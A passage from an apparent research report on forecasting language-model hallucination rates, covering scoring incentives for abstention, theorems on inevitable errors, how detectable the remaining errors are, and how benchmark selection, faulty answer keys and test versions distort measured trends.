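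Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the scoring rule along with each question, which they call an *open rubric*. When they did so, and had the model pick its better answer where abstaining earned nothing, the safeguard improved the score of all four models at every penalty. But without the safeguard, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than if they had abstained on every question. The models answered too often even when they were told the penalty for a mistake, so changing the scoring of a test will not by itself remove the errors of existing models.

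### Does the incentive argument hold up?

Evidence from training suggests that models can make fewer errors by learning when not to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that were rewarded for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. However, the final experiments used mathematics problems, which differ from questions about obscure facts.

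*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the argument. It holds that a language model must always produce a next word and has no mechanism for withholding an answer, so incentives can change only the style of what it writes. But "I don't know" is also a series of words, and models can learn when to produce it. In the *Nature* paper's rerun of SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of questions by default and on 1.5% when told to guess. Guessing added 5.8 correct answers and 55.9 wrong ones per hundred questions. Only about 9% of these extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave by default, so the model had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong.

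*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the more modest criticism, which is harder to answer, that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes of error but do not separate them empirically. A forecaster therefore can't use their theory to estimate how much of the present error rate better scoring would remove.

Results from 2026 models give the argument mixed support. Gemini 4 Carbon answers under 4% of AA-Omniscience questions wrongly, so any practical floor on that test is below 4%. The model leaves many questions without a full answer, as one would expect if it is still ignorant of many facts but admits it. The test also tells models to abstain rather than answer wrongly, which is close to an open rubric.

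If scoring were the main influence on developers, hallucination rates should have fallen after Artificial Analysis began publishing a prominent score that penalises wrong answers. Some did, but five months later OpenAI, where most of the argument's proponents worked, released GPT-5.5 with a rate of 86%. With a penalty of one point per error, developers can raise their score through knowledge alone, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads despite frequent guessing. A nine-point penalty would heavily favour Carbon. Fable 5.2, with about 12% wrong answers, would score 79 − 9 × 12, or about −29, which is worse than if it abstained on every question.

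### Are errors mathematically inevitable?

A separate line of work claims that no model can avoid hallucination, however it is trained. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines a hallucination as any disagreement between a model and a function that gives the true answer to every question. It shows that no computable model can match every such function.

The core of the proof is a diagonal argument. All possible models and all possible questions are numbered, and the true answer to each question is defined to differ from the answer given by the model with the same number. Every model is then wrong on at least one question. If each model appears in the list infinitely often, it is wrong on infinitely many.

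Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove a slightly stronger version, in which every model fails on the same set of true answers. They then explain that this matters little in practice, because an infinite number of questions can still be a tiny share of those people ask. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth, and so on. A model that fails on every question after the twentieth fails on infinitely many questions, but gives a wrong answer only about once in a million.

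Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough good training data can bring the probability of error arbitrarily close to zero, whatever the true answers are. Their proof uses a program that memorises the answer to every short question and returns nothing for longer ones. With 27 characters and questions of up to 20 characters, their formula requires more than 10³⁰ examples. They also assume that the training answers are always acceptable. The proof therefore shows that the inevitability theorem implies no particular error rate, but it doesn't show that any real model can reach a low one. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge this and add that realistic assumptions about language would reduce the data needed.

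The inevitability theorem also depends on counting "I don't know" as an error on some questions. If that answer were always acceptable, a model that gave no other would never hallucinate. Under SimpleQA's definitions, answering "I don't know" would lower accuracy but not add a wrong answer.

Later papers connect the theorem to more realistic questions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that users naturally ask about undecidable problems, which no program can solve in every case, and that any model must fail on infinitely many of them. A model can respond to these questions, too, without stating a falsehood. Suzuki and colleagues use the example of the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove. A yes or no would be wrong, but a model can correctly reply that the axioms do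 not settle it. The 2025 paper also argues that a model of limited size must lose some information that it cannot compress, which limits what it can know from memory, like the storage limits measured in bits per parameter.

### What search changes

Search weakens the link between errors and the singleton rate. A model can correctly state a fact that appeared once in training, or never, if it finds a page that states it. A limit for closed-book questions therefore does not apply to a chatbot with web access.

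The general inequality still applies to a model with search, as Kalai and colleagues point out, but the model should be better at telling valid answers from errors. The incentive to guess also remains, because accuracy scoring still rewards an answer over an abstention when a search finds nothing conclusive. Search does little to prevent mistakes in calculation or misreadings of the pages it finds, as HalluHard's high rate of unsupported claims with real citations illustrates. Some questions have no answer on any page, such as the birthday of someone who has never made it public, so even a model with perfect search can avoid an error on them only by abstaining.

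## Do the remaining errors become harder to detect?

Subtle errors probably make up a growing share of the remaining errors, because models have improved most at avoiding crude ones. There is less evidence that subtle errors are also growing in number. Evidence on whether people overlook more of them with each model generation is weaker still, because the available experiments on people used models from 2025 or earlier.

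### Three versions of the claim

The claim that errors are getting harder to detect can mean three things. The number of subtle errors may be rising. It may be falling, but more slowly than the number of obvious errors, so that subtle errors make up a larger share of the total. Or readers may be becoming more likely to miss a given kind of error, perhaps because the text around it is more accurate.

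To show that the number of subtle errors is growing, testers would have to ask several model generations the same questions and count each type of error per hundred questions. A rising share of subtle errors isn't enough, because that share can rise even while their number falls, if obvious errors fall faster. To show that readers miss more errors, testers would have to give them answers from old and new models and record which errors they catch.

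### KGHaluBench

One test, *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026), does sort errors by type. It draws random subjects from Wikidata, a public database of linked facts about people, places and things. The model has to write an overview of about 200 words that includes three requested facts, such as Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth and children. Each of 25 models answered ten sets of 150 questions.

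The first stage of grading compares the answer with the subject's Wikipedia description. If the two don't match, the model has failed to recognise the subject. The second stage checks the three facts, but only in answers that passed the first.

Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters failed to recognise the subject in 54.75% of the answers they attempted. Large proprietary models failed to do so in 11.91%, a relative fall of 78%. Robertson and colleagues report that errors of detail fell by "approximately 24.59%", but their results for individual models show that this is a fall in percentage points. The average was 51.5% for the five small models and 27.0% for six large proprietary models, a relative fall of 48%.

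Suppose a model makes 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and a better model makes 78% fewer obvious errors and 48% fewer subtle ones. The better model then makes 22 obvious errors and 52 subtle ones. The total has fallen by 63%, but the subtle share has risen from 50% to 70%. Misreading 24.59% as a relative fall would give 75 remaining subtle errors and a subtle share of 77%.

The two error rates have different denominators, however. The rate for details covers only answers that got the subject right, and large models get the subject right far more often. Combining the two rates for each model gives wrong details as a share of all the facts requested in attempted answers. This share is nearly the same for the small models (23.4%) and the large ones (23.8%). Each subject that a larger model learns to recognise brings three new chances to get a detail wrong, such as a birthplace.

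Answers with exactly one wrong detail were more common from the large models than from the small ones. Among answers about the right subject, the share with two or three wrong details fell from 53% for the small models to 19% for the large ones, while the fully correct share rose from 13% to 41%. The share with a single wrong detail therefore rose from 34% to 40%. Per hundred attempted answers, the number with a single wrong detail rose from roughly 15 to 35. This supports the strongest version of the claim that the remaining errors become harder to detect, if readers trust answers that are right except for one detail.

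The test has several weaknesses as evidence for that claim:

- It counts a requested fact as wrong if the answer leaves it out, although an omission isn't a false statement.
- The filter lets some answers about the wrong subject through. At the lenient setting that Robertson and colleagues favour, human judges rejected about a third of the answers it passed. Those answers then tend to fail the fact check, so some "wrong details" are really failures to recognise the subject.
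- It compares small and large models from 2024 and 2025, which is not the same as comparing successive generations.
- It never asked readers what they noticed. An overview of the wrong person is only an obvious error to someone who knows something about the right one.

The mix of errors changes similarly in HalluHard and in the study of impossible programming requests. In HalluHard, search barely reduced how often GPT-5.2 cited real sources that didn't support its claims. In the programming study, larger models improved least on plausible invented package names.

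### How many errors go unnoticed

The expected number of unnoticed errors is the sum, across error types, of the number of errors of each type times the chance that a reader misses an error of that type. It depends on these miss rates as much as on the mix of error types.

*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tested how well several models could find 346 altered figures in financial data. They caught 71% to 98% of the altered percentages, which were often implausible, but only 49% to 86% of the altered dollar amounts, which were subtler. For example, Boeing's cost of goods sold still looks normal for the industry after a 12.8% change. Even at the highest detection rates, the models missed 2% of the altered percentages and 14% of the altered dollar amounts.

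The table applies these two miss rates to the example above. For the older model, 2 of the 100 obvious errors and 14 of the 100 subtle errors go unnoticed, a total of 16. Obvious errors fall by 78% in every row.

| Subtle errors | All errors | Unnoticed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fall by 48% | 200 → 74 (−63%) | 16 → 7.7 (−52%) |
| Stay level | 200 → 122 (−39%) | 16 → 14.4 (−10%) |
| Fall by 48%, but the checker misses 28% of them | 200 → 74 (−63%) | 16 → 15.0 (−6%) |

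If only the mix changes, unnoticed errors fall almost as fast as the total. They fall much more slowly if the number of subtle errors stays level, as it did per attempted answer in KGHaluBench. If the miss rate for subtle errors doubles, the headline error rate can fall by nearly two-thirds while a reader who relies on the checker is left with almost as many unnoticed errors as before. Forecasting unnoticed errors therefore requires knowing how miss rates are changing.

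### Two studies from 2024

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, brought attention to the idea that better models make errors that are harder to detect. It compared 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, all released between 2020 and 2023, on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reformatting information. Early models often produced nothing that counted as an answer. Later models, trained to follow instructions, gave plausible wrong answers instead, and non-answers almost disappeared with GPT-4. This amounts to a rise in what is now called the AA hallucination rate.

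That part of the finding applies only to the period studied. Many of the early non-answers were garbled text rather than admissions of ignorance. Since then, the AA hallucination rate has risen and fallen sharply from one release to the next.

Zhou and colleagues also asked people, mostly non-experts, to judge whether answers were correct. They often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they could tell were hard. This mistake was reasonably rare only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to verify. The study plots these mistakes against question difficulty, not model age. It is good evidence that people miss errors, but it doesn't establish that they miss a larger share of the errors newer models make.

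The other study, *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (Hron, Culp and colleagues, 2024), looked at automatic detection. The researchers trained models from scratch on facts in a fixed form (a subject, a relation and an object), so they knew exactly what each model's training data contained. Larger models trained for longer made fewer errors, down to about 5% on facts from that data. The researchers then trained a separate detector for each model. Detectors for the more accurate models scored lower on a measure that combines *recall*, the share of errors caught, with *precision*, the share of flagged statements that are wrong.

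Some of this decline may come from errors becoming rarer. Take a detector that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of true statements. If half of all statements are false, 94% of its flags are right. If only 5% are false, 46% are right, even though the detector is the same and each error is no harder to spot. Precision clearly depends on the error rate, although Hron and colleagues hold that their measure doesn't. Their models were also tiny, with at most 1.6 billion parameters. Whatever the cause, the decline matters to users, because people soon ignore a detector when most of its warnings are false.

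### Errors that repeat and errors that don't

Many detectors ask a model the same question several times and flag answers that vary. They miss a wrong answer that the model repeats every time. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) sampled three answers per question from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One model, for example, said all three times that the footballer Masahito Noto's sport was baseball.

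Darshan and colleagues scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing gives 0.5. Checking for disagreement scored 0.80 to 0.96 on wrong answers that varied, but 0.34 to 0.55 on wrong answers that repeated. They note that this comparison is partly circular, because they used agreement both to sort the errors and to detect them. With measures that don't reuse the sorting rule, the gap shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.08–0.29, but it remained in all twelve combinations of model and question set.

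Repeated errors made up between 16% and 77% of all errors, depending on the model and the questions. Whether a model repeats an error depends partly on the model, not just the question. Two of the models both failed on 347 questions, and on 181 of these, one repeated its wrong answer while the other varied. In Kalai and colleagues' test of answering twice, about a third of the wrong answers from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 survived, compared with two-thirds of those from Claude Opus 4.5. Each study covers only one point in time, so these results don't show whether the repeated share is rising, which a forecaster would want to know.

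Long answers raise the same problem. Chakrabarti tested semantic entropy, a detector that measures how much the meaning varies between repeated answers. The signal was 28% to 34% weaker on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run, and there were nearly four times as many follow-on claims as first ones. The signal on follow-on claims also weakened with model size, from 0.26 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.17 for the version with 8 billion parameters. Larger models may therefore be more consistently wrong, but their true claims probably vary less too, and a detector depends on the difference in variation between true and false claims.

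Errors that come and go are also hard to detect, because a user who asks once may see only the correct answer. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in families of four, a seed prompt and three close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter measure, at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

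A model that succeeds on 97% of independent tries would get four in a row right 89% of the time, so repetition alone could account for most of that drop. The five best models also got at least one of four tries right in every family. Most of their failures therefore look like occasional lapses that a second or third try would expose, which makes them easier to detect than a wrong answer the model gives every time.

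The exam also shows that obvious errors haven't gone away. Kelly and colleagues chose prompts on which a failure looks absurd, and kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five recent models had got it wrong. Because of this selection, the exam can't be used to estimate how common such errors are in ordinary use. It also provides little evidence about errors in facts recalled from memory, since 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

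### Checking one model with another

A second model is a cheap way to check the first, but it helps only if the two make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two models both accept the same false claim:

shared error = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, then 0.5% would get past both if their errors were independent. At worst, 5% would get past both, because the weaker model would accept every false claim that the better one accepts. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.25 between models' text answers. At that level, about 2.1% of false claims get past both, so the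 weaker model misses about 43% of the better model's errors instead of 10%.

In tests of 15 open models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Half of all the test claims were false, because they came in pairs with exactly one true claim each. The share of false claims among those accepted would be lower if the claims came from a model that is usually right.

Pairing models from different developers, a common remedy, helped very little. Gorbett and colleagues also read each model's judgement from its internal activity, using simple classifiers called probes. With one kind of probe, pairing across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, shared errors rose slightly. Pairing across families does little because much of the overlap comes from the first term of the formula, which depends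 only on how often each model is wrong. A checker's accuracy therefore matters more than how different it is from the other model. Adding more checkers also has limits. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Kohli that a panel of nine leading models provides only about two votes' worth of independent information.

Shared errors may become relatively more common as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared large collections of models and found that they often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models agreed more when both were wrong. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, models from different families got nearly everything right and made identical errors on the hardest questions. The reason could be overlapping training data, or wrong reference answers that make all the good models look wrong together. By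 the formula, a rising correlation doesn't necessarily mean more shared errors, because lower error rates reduce their number. But it does make agreement between two models less reassuring than their separate accuracy suggests.

### People as checkers

Experiments on people have given mixed results. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) had people evaluate several models over three rounds and found that fluent writing and citations could hide factual errors from them. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no evidence that people who consulted a model were more accurate than the model alone. But they leaned less towards the model's answer when it was wrong, and they caught more of its mistakes if they had seen arguments for both possible answers.

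People did better in *CANDY* (2025), which asked them to judge Chinese news claims. Working alone, they judged 58% to 73% of the claims correctly, depending on their education and the age of the claims. The model alone scored 78% on older claims and 71% on newer ones, and people with both the model and the web scored 77% to 88%. But the study had only 48 participants, split across four levels of education and four conditions, so each figure comes from about three people. They were also judging claims already in circulation, which differs from finding one wrong detail in a model's otherwise accurate answer.

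### Evidence that detection is improving

Automatic checkers detect errors far better when they have sources. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested detectors on questions about scientists. Those given only the model's answer or its internal signals had an AUC between 0.52 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing. A checker given full profiles of the scientists scored 0.93 to 0.99. A plausible error is still easy to find if a reliable page contradicts it, so better search can help checkers miss fewer errors even as the errors become subtler. Better search helps less with facts that few pages cover.

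Checkers also improve as models do. On the altered financial figures, detection rose from 51% with Llama 3 70B to 87% with Qwen3.5, a newer and larger model. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) planted errors in texts and had Gemini 3 Flash improve the texts. Without a hint, the model fixed 75% of swapped names and 83% to 85% of errors such as reversed causes or missing key facts. A hint from a user raised these rates by 6 to 11 points. Swapped names, a kind of small factual error that KGHaluBench counts as an error of detail, were the hardest to fix with or without a hint.

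Gorbett and colleagues detect some errors without a reference answer by asking a model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. But a model whose false answers are consistent with each other passes the test, so the method finds fewer errors in models that contradict themselves less. The researchers also trained a detector to spot false claims that two models both accept. It scored 0.82 on the kind of data it was trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on unfamiliar data.

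When a model abstains, it avoids subtle errors that someone would otherwise have to find. In KGHaluBench, GPT-4.1 mini abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and GPT-5 mini on about half. Per hundred questions, GPT-5 mini described the wrong subject 4 times, compared with 22 for GPT-4.1 mini, and got 39 details wrong, compared with 88. The models differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that abstaining reduces both kinds of error, with a larger proportional drop in the more obvious wrong-subject errors.

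A very low total error rate also limits how many subtle errors can remain. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 53% of AA-Omniscience questions wrongly, and Gemini 4 Carbon answers under 4% wrongly on the newer version of the test. Even if all of Carbon's errors are subtle, it makes fewer subtle errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, unless they were less than about a thirteenth of the older model's errors. It is therefore hard to argue that subtle errors are becoming more common on short questions with that much abstention. An increase is more plausible in long answers, where a model with more knowledge also writes more that could be wrong.

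## How do worn-out tests, question selection and wrong answer keys distort the trend?

The wrong-answer share of Google's models on AA-Omniscience fell from 53% to under 4%, too large a drop for changes in the test to explain. But many gains from one model generation to the next are only a few percentage points, and a change in the questions, reference answers or instructions can shift results by that much even if the models don't change. Some of these distortions exaggerate progress and others hide it.

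### Questions chosen because earlier models failed them

Test makers want hard questions, so they try out questions on existing models and keep the ones those models get wrong. This lowers the scores of the models they used, but not necessarily those of later models.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and always give the answers they know. Suppose also that the second model is as likely to know an answer the first one lacks as any other. A test maker keeps only the 40 questions that the first model missed. The first model now scores 0%, and the second gets 24 of the 40 right, or 60%. If the second model came out a year later, a chart of these scores would show a large improvement, even though both models know the same number of answers in the full pool.

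Real models' knowledge overlaps, because some facts are easy for all of them. If the second model knows 48 of the 60 answers the first knows and 12 of the other 40, it scores 30% on the test. The apparent progress is half as large but still false, because both models know 60 answers. The effect also shrinks if the first model's answers vary between attempts, because it will then get some of the selected questions right on a second try.

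SimpleQA's rule was much milder than this, since it required only one wrong answer out of four. For most of the work, Wei and colleagues took all four answers from GPT-4 models of various dates, then replaced one with GPT-3.5 to make the questions slightly easier. If each of the four models knew 60% of the answers, independently of the others, this rule would keep 87% of the questions and lower each model's score only from 60% to 54%. If all four knew exactly the same facts, their scores would fall to zero. Versions of GPT-4 presumably share much of their knowledge, so the real drop lies somewhere in between. It was far from total, since GPT-4o still scored 38%. Claude models also scored low, though they weren't used in the selection, so the questions are evidently hard for other models too.

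SimpleQA Verified added a second round of selection. When choosing among questions that shared a source, resembled each other or belonged to an overrepresented category, Haas and colleagues favoured those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. They then ran 13 models on both the original SimpleQA and the new test, using the same grader. The table gives F-scores for eight of these models. The scores on the original test were calculated from the published differences.

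| Model | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 34.9 | −3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.1 | 18.7 | −4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.3 | 28.3 | −4.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.9 | 39.9 | −1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1 | 55.6 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 50.5 | 52.3 | +1.8 |
| o3 | 50.0 | 51.9 | +1.9 |
| o4-mini | 20.5 | 23.4 | +2.9 |

GPT-4o, which helped select the questions, scored 3.5 points lower on the new test than on the original. The two Claude models, which are closely related to another model that helped select the questions, each scored about 4 points lower. These three drops and o4-mini's gain are the only statistically significant changes among the 13 models. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 was 12.1 points on the original test and 17.4 on the new one, so OpenAI's progress looks 44% larger on the new test even though both tests compare the same two models.

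Selection probably explains much of this, but perhaps not all of it, because the new test also has corrected answers and a different mix of subjects. Google's newer models fit the pattern less well. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only 1.4 points, although its predecessor was the third model used to select questions.

AA-Omniscience has a similar bias of unknown size. Jackson and colleagues tested each question on models from many leading laboratories and used the results to make the set hard enough. The models of late 2025 therefore probably score somewhat lower on it than they would on an unfiltered set, and some of the improvement since then comes from that lower starting point.

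### Wrong reference answers

An *answer-key error* is a reference answer that is wrong, ambiguous or out of date. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions have such a problem. They had a person re-answer 1,000 questions and compared the results with the answer key. Setting aside grading mistakes, 13 disagreements were that person's slips, such as giving only a year when the question asked for a month and year. The other 28 came from faults in the test. Some questions were ambiguous, for example about whether a distance between cities was by road or by air. Reputable sources disagreed about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. Another question had two right answers because an exhibition had shown John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce in both 2014 and 2015.

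If a share *k* of the keys is wrong and a model always answers, its measured error rate is roughly

measured error = *k* + (1 − *k*) × true error

The formula assumes that a model never gives the same wrong answer as the key. With *k* at 3%, a fall in the true error rate from 2% to 1% appears as a fall from about 5% to 4%, a reduction of only a fifth instead of a half. The table shows how this affects the estimated halving time if the true error rate halves every 12 months.

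| True error | Measured error | Apparent halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 40% → 20% | 41.8% → 22.4% | 13 months |
| 10% → 5% | 12.7% → 7.9% | 17 months |
| 2% → 1% | 4.9% → 4.0% | 38 months |

Wrong answer keys distort the trend little while error rates are high, as they were on SimpleQA in 2024, but they make steady progress look like a slowdown once error rates are low.

A forecaster can solve the formula for the true error, but an accurate result requires a precise value of *k*. Wei and colleagues found 28 faulty questions in a sample of 1,000, which puts *k* between about 1.8% and 3.8%. A measured error rate of 4% could therefore mean a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 2.2%. Trends below about 5% on such a test aren't worth extrapolating until someone has checked the answer keys more thoroughly.

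Haas and colleagues checked the answer keys by using several models with web search to look for conflicts between sources, then reviewing the results. Among questions with non-numeric answers, they dropped 101 that were ambiguous or had more than one supported answer, and corrected others where they could. They also dropped 44 numeric questions for which some source differed from the key by more than 5%. Some dates were more or less precise than the question required. Among about 200 numeric answers, they classed 16 as identifiers, codes or data errors rather than real quantities.

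These repairs, together with the acceptable ranges for numeric answers, raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 54.0 to 58.4. Removing the faulty non-numeric questions added 2.1 points, and the ranges added 1.9. The total gain is larger than the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 on the finished test.

The 145 questions that Haas and colleagues dropped were 12% of those left at that stage, four times the share that Wei and colleagues had estimated to be faulty. The difference is partly because the two teams used different standards. Another reason is probably that selecting hard questions also selects faulty ones, since a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong.

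When a test maker keeps only the questions that a model appears to miss, the share of faulty questions rises as models improve. Suppose a pool of 1,000 questions contains 30 with wrong answer keys. If the model knows 60% of the answers, the test maker keeps 388 sound questions and the 30 faulty ones, so 7% of the new test is faulty. If the model knows 95%, only about 49 sound questions remain with the same 30 faulty ones, so 38% of the test is faulty. A test maker who removes easy questions therefore has to check the rest much more carefully as models improve.

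### Facts that go out of date

A reference answer can be right when someone writes it and wrong two years later. Outdated answers distort trends more than answers that were wrong from the start, because their share grows over time and they mainly affect newer models. The grader marks a newer model wrong for giving the current answer, but accepts the outdated answer from an older model whose training data ended around the time of the test.

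Suppose a model line's true error rate is 4%, 2% and 1% in three successive years. Over the same period, the share of wrong answers in the test's answer key rises from 3% to 4% to 5%, because one answer in a hundred goes out of date each year. The measured error rates are then 6.9%, 5.9% and 6.0%, so the test shows no progress in the last year even though the true error rate halved.

Wei and colleagues tried to keep out of SimpleQA any question whose answer could change over time. They didn't allow a question such as who Meredith's partner is in *Grey's Anatomy*, because a new season could change the answer, but they allowed it for season 13. They also banned adding "as of 2023" to a question, which they thought was contrived. They removed any question if the person checking it didn't confirm that its answer would stay the same. For knowledge that changes quickly, they point to a separate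 test, FreshQA.

Jackson and colleagues require AA-Omniscience questions to include context such as software version numbers. They rejected a question about when Python's documentation was last modified because it depended too much on one source. Its answer would also have expired at the next edit. Answers to legal questions can still go out of date, since a legislature can amend the section a question asks about. The one-in-a-hundred rate above is only an illustration, but a forecaster who relies on an old test can measure the real rate by rechecking a random sample of its answers.

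### Why progress seems to stall before a test is retired

If a model line's error rate halves with each generation, from 40% to 20%, 10%, 5% and 2.5%, its accuracy rises by 20 points, then 10, then 5, then 2.5. This looks like a plateau on a chart of accuracy. Plotting the error rate on a logarithmic scale shows the steady improvement, but it also makes the effect of wrong answer keys more visible. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers truthfully can't score much above 97%.

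Random variation also matters more when scores are near the ceiling. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a score of 95% has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. That makes it hard to tell a model with a 4% error rate from one with a 6% error rate, although the second makes 50% more errors.

Test makers eventually replace a test that no longer separates the best models. OpenAI created SimpleQA because older question sets, including TriviaQA from 2017 and Natural Questions from 2019, had reached this point. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its general index in January 2026, VentureBeat reported that top models scored 50 or below on the new scale. Eight months later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond from the index, describing the test as saturated.

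Removing easy questions lowers a model's score even if its answers stay the same. In their last selection step, Haas and colleagues discarded 73 of 1,073 questions, all of which the three models used for selection had answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score fell from 58.4 to 55.6. If it had answered all 73 correctly, its accuracy would have fallen by about the same amount, so we can't learn anything about the model from the drop.

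Removing questions from a test doesn't change the proportional trend in errors if all the models being compared had answered those questions correctly. If a test maker removes 300 such questions from a test of 1,000, the error rate of a new model with 100 errors rises from 10% to 14.3%, and that of last year's model with 200 errors rises from 20% to 28.6%. The new model still makes half as many errors.

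This result does not hold for older models that got some of the removed questions wrong. Suppose an older model had made 400 errors, 150 of them on the removed questions. Removing those questions lowers its error rate from 40% to 35.7%, while the newer models' rates rise. Between the oldest and newest models, the original test shows two halvings and the shortened one only about 1.3. Dropping saturated questions therefore leaves out the progress models made on them.

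### From AA-Omniscience version 1 to 1.1

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis updated its test to version 1.1. According to its methodology, the new version leaves out saturated questions and the 600 that the company had published from version 1, adds new questions, and revises ambiguous or faulty ones. Removing easy questions lowers scores, but correcting wrong answer keys should raise them.

Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that net scores fell by 2 points on average between the two versions of the test, but the median change was only 0.6 points. The average is larger because a minority of models lost much more than the rest. The company attributes the lower scores to the removal of saturated questions, not to any decline in the models, and warns against comparing the two versions directly.

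The warning matters most for Claude Fable 5.2, the current leader, because Fable 5.1's published result comes from version 1. Mixing the versions gives a rise in net score from about 43 to 67, or 24 points. If Fable 5.1 would score the average 2 points lower on version 1.1, the real rise was about 26. According to the announcement, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest net score on version 1.1 in late October, at 48. Fable 5.1 was in the same index, so it scored no more than 48, and Fable 5.2 is at least 19 points ahead of it. The change of version therefore can't explain Fable 5.2's improvement, though it would obscure a difference as small as the one between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

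The grader in this series changed as well as the questions. Jackson and colleagues originally used a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash. By the summer of 2026 the grader was Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and in August Artificial Analysis replaced that with GPT-5.6 Luna. The company updated its published results to match the August change, so scores on the live leaderboard shared one grader, but a series pieced together from old copies of the leaderboard mixes scores from different graders.

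### How to join two versions of a test

The best way to join results from two versions of a test is to run the old models on the new version. Artificial Analysis could do this for 86 models when it launched version 1.1. Once a developer withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can test it again, so a forecaster has to estimate its score on the new version.

The estimate relies on models with results on both versions. The forecaster calculates how much each model's result changed between versions, applies the typical change to the withdrawn model, and treats the spread of the changes as added uncertainty. Prompts, graders and settings should be the same in both rounds, or the forecaster will mistake their effects for a difference in difficulty.

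Haas and colleagues' data on 13 models are enough to try joining the SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified scores into one series. On average, the models' F-scores were 0.3 points lower on SimpleQA Verified, and the differences had a standard deviation of 2.4. OpenAI's o1-preview isn't among the 13, but it scored 44.8 on the original test in 2024. Applying the average difference gives an estimated score of 44.5 on the new test, with a plausible range of about 40 to 49. The newer o3 scored 51.9 on the new test, so the joined series gives a gain of between 3 and 12 points.

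A join that relies on a single linking model is much riskier. Using GPT-4o alone would put o1-preview at 41.3, and using o3 alone would put it at 46.7. The data give no basis for choosing between them, because o1-preview is close to GPT-4o in age but, like o3, reasons before answering.

Any such join assumes that the missing model's error rate would have changed in the same way as the linking models' rates. This assumption often fails for the oldest models, which are also the most likely to be missing. In the shortened-test example, the two newer models' error rates both rose by a factor of 1.43. Applying that factor to the oldest model turns 40% into 57%, but its true rate on the shortened test is under 36%. Adding the newer models' average rise in percentage points gives about 46%, which is closer but still too high. Linking models should therefore be similar in ability to the missing one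 and, because of selection effects, preferably come from several developers.

Some researchers link many different tests rather than two versions of the same test. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does this to place models from different periods on a single scale of ability, and Artificial Analysis launched a Progress Index with the same aim in October. These scales measure general ability, so forecasters can't get a factual error rate from them. They also show that linking tests can rank models correctly and still get the trend wrong.

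Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a scale of model quality and used it to estimate how fast AI prices fall after adjusting for quality. The main estimate was a fall of 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. When Zhu excluded tests with signs of leaked answers, the ranking of models hardly changed (its correlation with the original ranking was 0.998), but the estimated price trend moved by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the main estimate.

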